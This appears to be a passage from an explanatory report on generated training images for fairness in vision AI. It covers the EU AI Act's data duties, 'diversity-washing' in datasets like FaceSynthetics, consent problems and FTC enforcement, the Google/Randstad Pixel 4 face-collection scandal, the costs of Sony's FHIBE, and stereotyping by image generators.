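In December 2026, developers can therefore use the permission, but the duty to have representative data does not yet apply. This timing is deliberate, because developers need to check for bias before the deadline. Formally, the permission dates from 2 February 2025, when the chapter containing Article 4a began to apply, although the article did not exist until July 2026.

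The EU postponed the duty mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European standard on managing bias was still a draft in November 2026, according to the listing for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute.

A system put on the market before those dates has to comply with Article 10 only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission can also limit Article 10 for AI in regulated products where the product's own safety law protects people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where, so the maker of a skin cancer classifier can't yet be sure how much of the article will apply.

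### Diversity-washing

A dataset can meet every numerical target for representation and still contain little information about some groups. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) uses the term "diversity-washing" for this superficial use of generated images to answer criticism of a dataset. Some of its examples come from earlier work in which one of the two built generated datasets to test face recognition systems.

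In the first example, they used commercial software from Synthesis AI to generate faces with race chosen at random. Most of the faces were white, and the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. The set still looked diverse at first glance, and it had equal numbers of women and men.

The other example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 invented people. Software built them from scans of 511 real people, or about 196 invented people per scan. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women or of Hispanic, Arab or Indian people of either sex. If each scan was used equally often, the dataset has nearly 5,900 Black men, enough to pass any likely coverage threshold, but all their faces come from those 30 scans.

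FaceSynthetics supports the argument better because counting its faces by race and sex doesn't reveal the problem. The same count would have revealed the problem with the Synthesis AI faces, so that dataset needed only an ordinary coverage audit. Whitney and Norman didn't train a system on either dataset, so they can't say how much harm the lack of variety does.

The face recognition experiments described earlier give some support to both sides. The synthetic people that Karpukhin and colleagues generated for rare groups tended to look alike. But the FRCSyn winner ADMIS recognised real Asian women more accurately after adding generated faces, even though its main generator was trained on images of few Asian people. The added faces therefore did more than make the dataset look diverse.

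A developer can therefore answer the charge by testing the system on real people from the group. It would also help to publish, for each group, the number of images and the number of real people they derive from. A buyer would have a very different impression of "5,900 Black men" after learning that they were made from 30 scans.

Whitney and Norman also worry that a more diverse dataset makes face recognition itself look more acceptable, including to the police. The concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to photographs of real people who agreed to take part. It is about whether to build the system at all, so improving the images wouldn't resolve it.

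### Consent at one remove

The second half of Whitney and Norman's argument is about the people whose pictures were used to train the generator. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people about how they collect data. In several settlements, it has required a company to delete the data and the models trained on it. Losing a model can cost much more than a fine, so companies have a strong reason to ask for consent properly.

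Generated images weaken this threat. If a company trains a face recognition system on invented people, nobody in the training set can complain of deception. An investigator would have to trace the system back through the generated images and the generator to the photographs the generator learned from, which may be impossible without good records.

Whitney and Norman use Rite Aid as an example of the problem. The American pharmacy chain's face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely criminals. It had been trained on camera footage from the chain's shops, without the consent of the people filmed. The FTC acted against the chain for using the system unfairly. Whitney and Norman argue that an earlier case about deceptive collection could have prevented the harm, but that no such case would have been possible if the company had used generated faces.

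The argument is strongest for generators trained on web photographs, because the people in them usually weren't asked for consent. Generating new faces doesn't fix this, and as earlier sections described, some generators copy training images or may reuse real people's identities. It's also harder for people to withdraw, because they can ask a company to delete a photograph but can't easily have it remove what a generator learned from that photograph.

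The objection is weaker as a claim about what the law can cover. The FTC's orders cover "affected work product", which could include a generator and the images it made. The obstacle is proof, and a record of each image's source would provide much of it. Whitney and Norman themselves recommend that kind of documentation. The objection would mostly not apply to a generator trained only on pictures of people who had agreed to this use.

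### The alternative of photographing people

The main reply to Whitney and Norman is that collecting real pictures can also harm people. In 2019 Google wanted more pictures of darker-skinned faces for the face unlock feature on its Pixel 4 phone. Face recognition worked less well on darker skin, partly because datasets contained too few such faces, and Google was trying to fill that gap.

Google used workers from a recruitment firm, Randstad. Fortune (2019) reported that they approached homeless people, students and people attending the BET Awards in Atlanta. Many of those approached said later that they hadn't known the forms they signed allowed this use of their faces. *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (Wong, 2019) describes an offer of a $5 gift card and quotes a former worker who said they chose homeless people as "the least likely to say anything to the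 media". According to Android Authority, other workers told the New York Daily News that they had orders to lie and to hide that they were recording.

Accounts differ on how much Google knew. Some workers said Google managers had told them to target homeless people. Slashdot's *Google Contractors Reportedly Targeted Homeless People For Pixel 4 Facial Recognition* relays another account, in which a manager asked for people with darker skin but did not specify homeless people. Google suspended the programme, as The Next Web's *Google exploited homeless black people to develop the Pixel 4’s facial recognition* (2019) reported.

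With a good enough generator, Google might not have needed to approach anyone in Atlanta. Whitney and Norman partly accept this point, noting that collecting data about disadvantaged groups can make them more visible to institutions that then use the data against them, and that a face recognition system becomes better at recognising the particular people whose images it was trained on.

But the way the pictures were collected harmed the people in Atlanta, and there are better ways to collect them. Sony's research arm, Sony AI, built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from pictures of people who had agreed to take part. *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) contrasts this with the usual practice of copying pictures from the web without consent or payment. FHIBE includes almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*,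 they received detailed information about the project and its risks before consenting.

Sony's FHIBE dataset was expensive to build. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the Nature article on the project, reports that Sony bought 28,703 images from three data vendors for nearly $308,500 and kept 10,318 of them, or 36%. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 for each image kept, compared with two cents for each image Chameleon accepted. Neither figure includes staff costs, and 25 people worked on FHIBE at least part-time.

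The comparison exaggerates the difference for a developer with a small gap to fill. Chameleon's face dataset needed at least 172 more pictures. At the price Sony paid its vendors, allowing for the images it rejected, 172 usable photographs would cost about $5,100. Legal work and quality checks would add to that, perhaps a lot. A company selling a medical or security product could probably afford it, but a student might not be able to.

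Sony made FHIBE to evaluate fairness and robustness, as Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, so it can't replace generated training images. It is still useful here because developers need real test photographs regardless of how they train. But its 2,000 people, spread evenly over two sexes, ten skin tones and six age bands, would come to about 17 per combination, while confirming a gain of ten percentage points can take more than 200.

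### Who decides what a group looks like

Someone who agrees to be photographed brings their own face, hair and clothes, whereas those of a generated person come from a designer or a model. Whitney and Norman point out that Microsoft published little about how it chose the hair, clothing and expressions in FaceSynthetics, although these can carry cultural meaning. They argue that such choices shift power from the groups shown in the images to the companies that make them.

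In many of the systems described earlier, no person makes the choice. Chameleon's prompt might name a Middle Eastern woman and leave most of her appearance to DALL·E 2. The program by Chang and colleagues relies on CLIP to classify people as dark-skinned or feminine-looking. Basu and colleagues keep the generated images closest to a group's average, and RoentGen-v2 discards a generated patient if a classifier doesn't detect the requested race. The last two methods could remove images of people who are unusual for their group.

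Generated images that show a group in a narrow or stereotyped way would also damage the training data. Suppose 90% of the Middle Eastern women in a generator's images wear headscarves, but only 40% of the real women in the test set do. A classifier that learned to rely on the headscarf would miss the 60% of real women who don't wear one. Chameleon's realism test would not detect this problem, because each image could look convincing on its own.

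There is good evidence that generators associate groups with particular roles. For example, Girrbach and colleagues found a link between LAION-400M and the roles in which Stable Diffusion draws women. But a developer filling a coverage gap names the group in the prompt, so how the generator draws that group on request matters more.

There is less evidence on that. Flux.2's faces became more alike when Karpukhin and colleagues named the groups in their prompts. We would expect this if the model had a standard face for each group, but the test doesn't show which features the model repeated. RoentGen-v2 may exaggerate racial differences in chest X-rays, which would be a similar fault.

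Whitney and Norman cite a related mistake with real photographs. Researchers trained a model to guess sexual orientation from faces, and a later analysis by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the model relied on stereotyped aspects of people's appearance. A generator conditioned on labels such as sexual orientation could learn the same stereotypes and draw them as if they defined the group.

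A developer can look for stereotypes by comparing how often features such as headscarves, glasses or particular hairstyles appear in generated and real pictures of the same group. Members of the group should help choose the features, since outsiders may not notice what is wrong.

Whitney and Norman go further and suggest that communities generate images of themselves. They give no example of a group that has done this, so it is unclear how well it would work. People who correct or reject pictures of their own group add information that the generator lacked. But if its training data included too few people like them, they may have to reject almost everything it produces, or supply photographs of their own.
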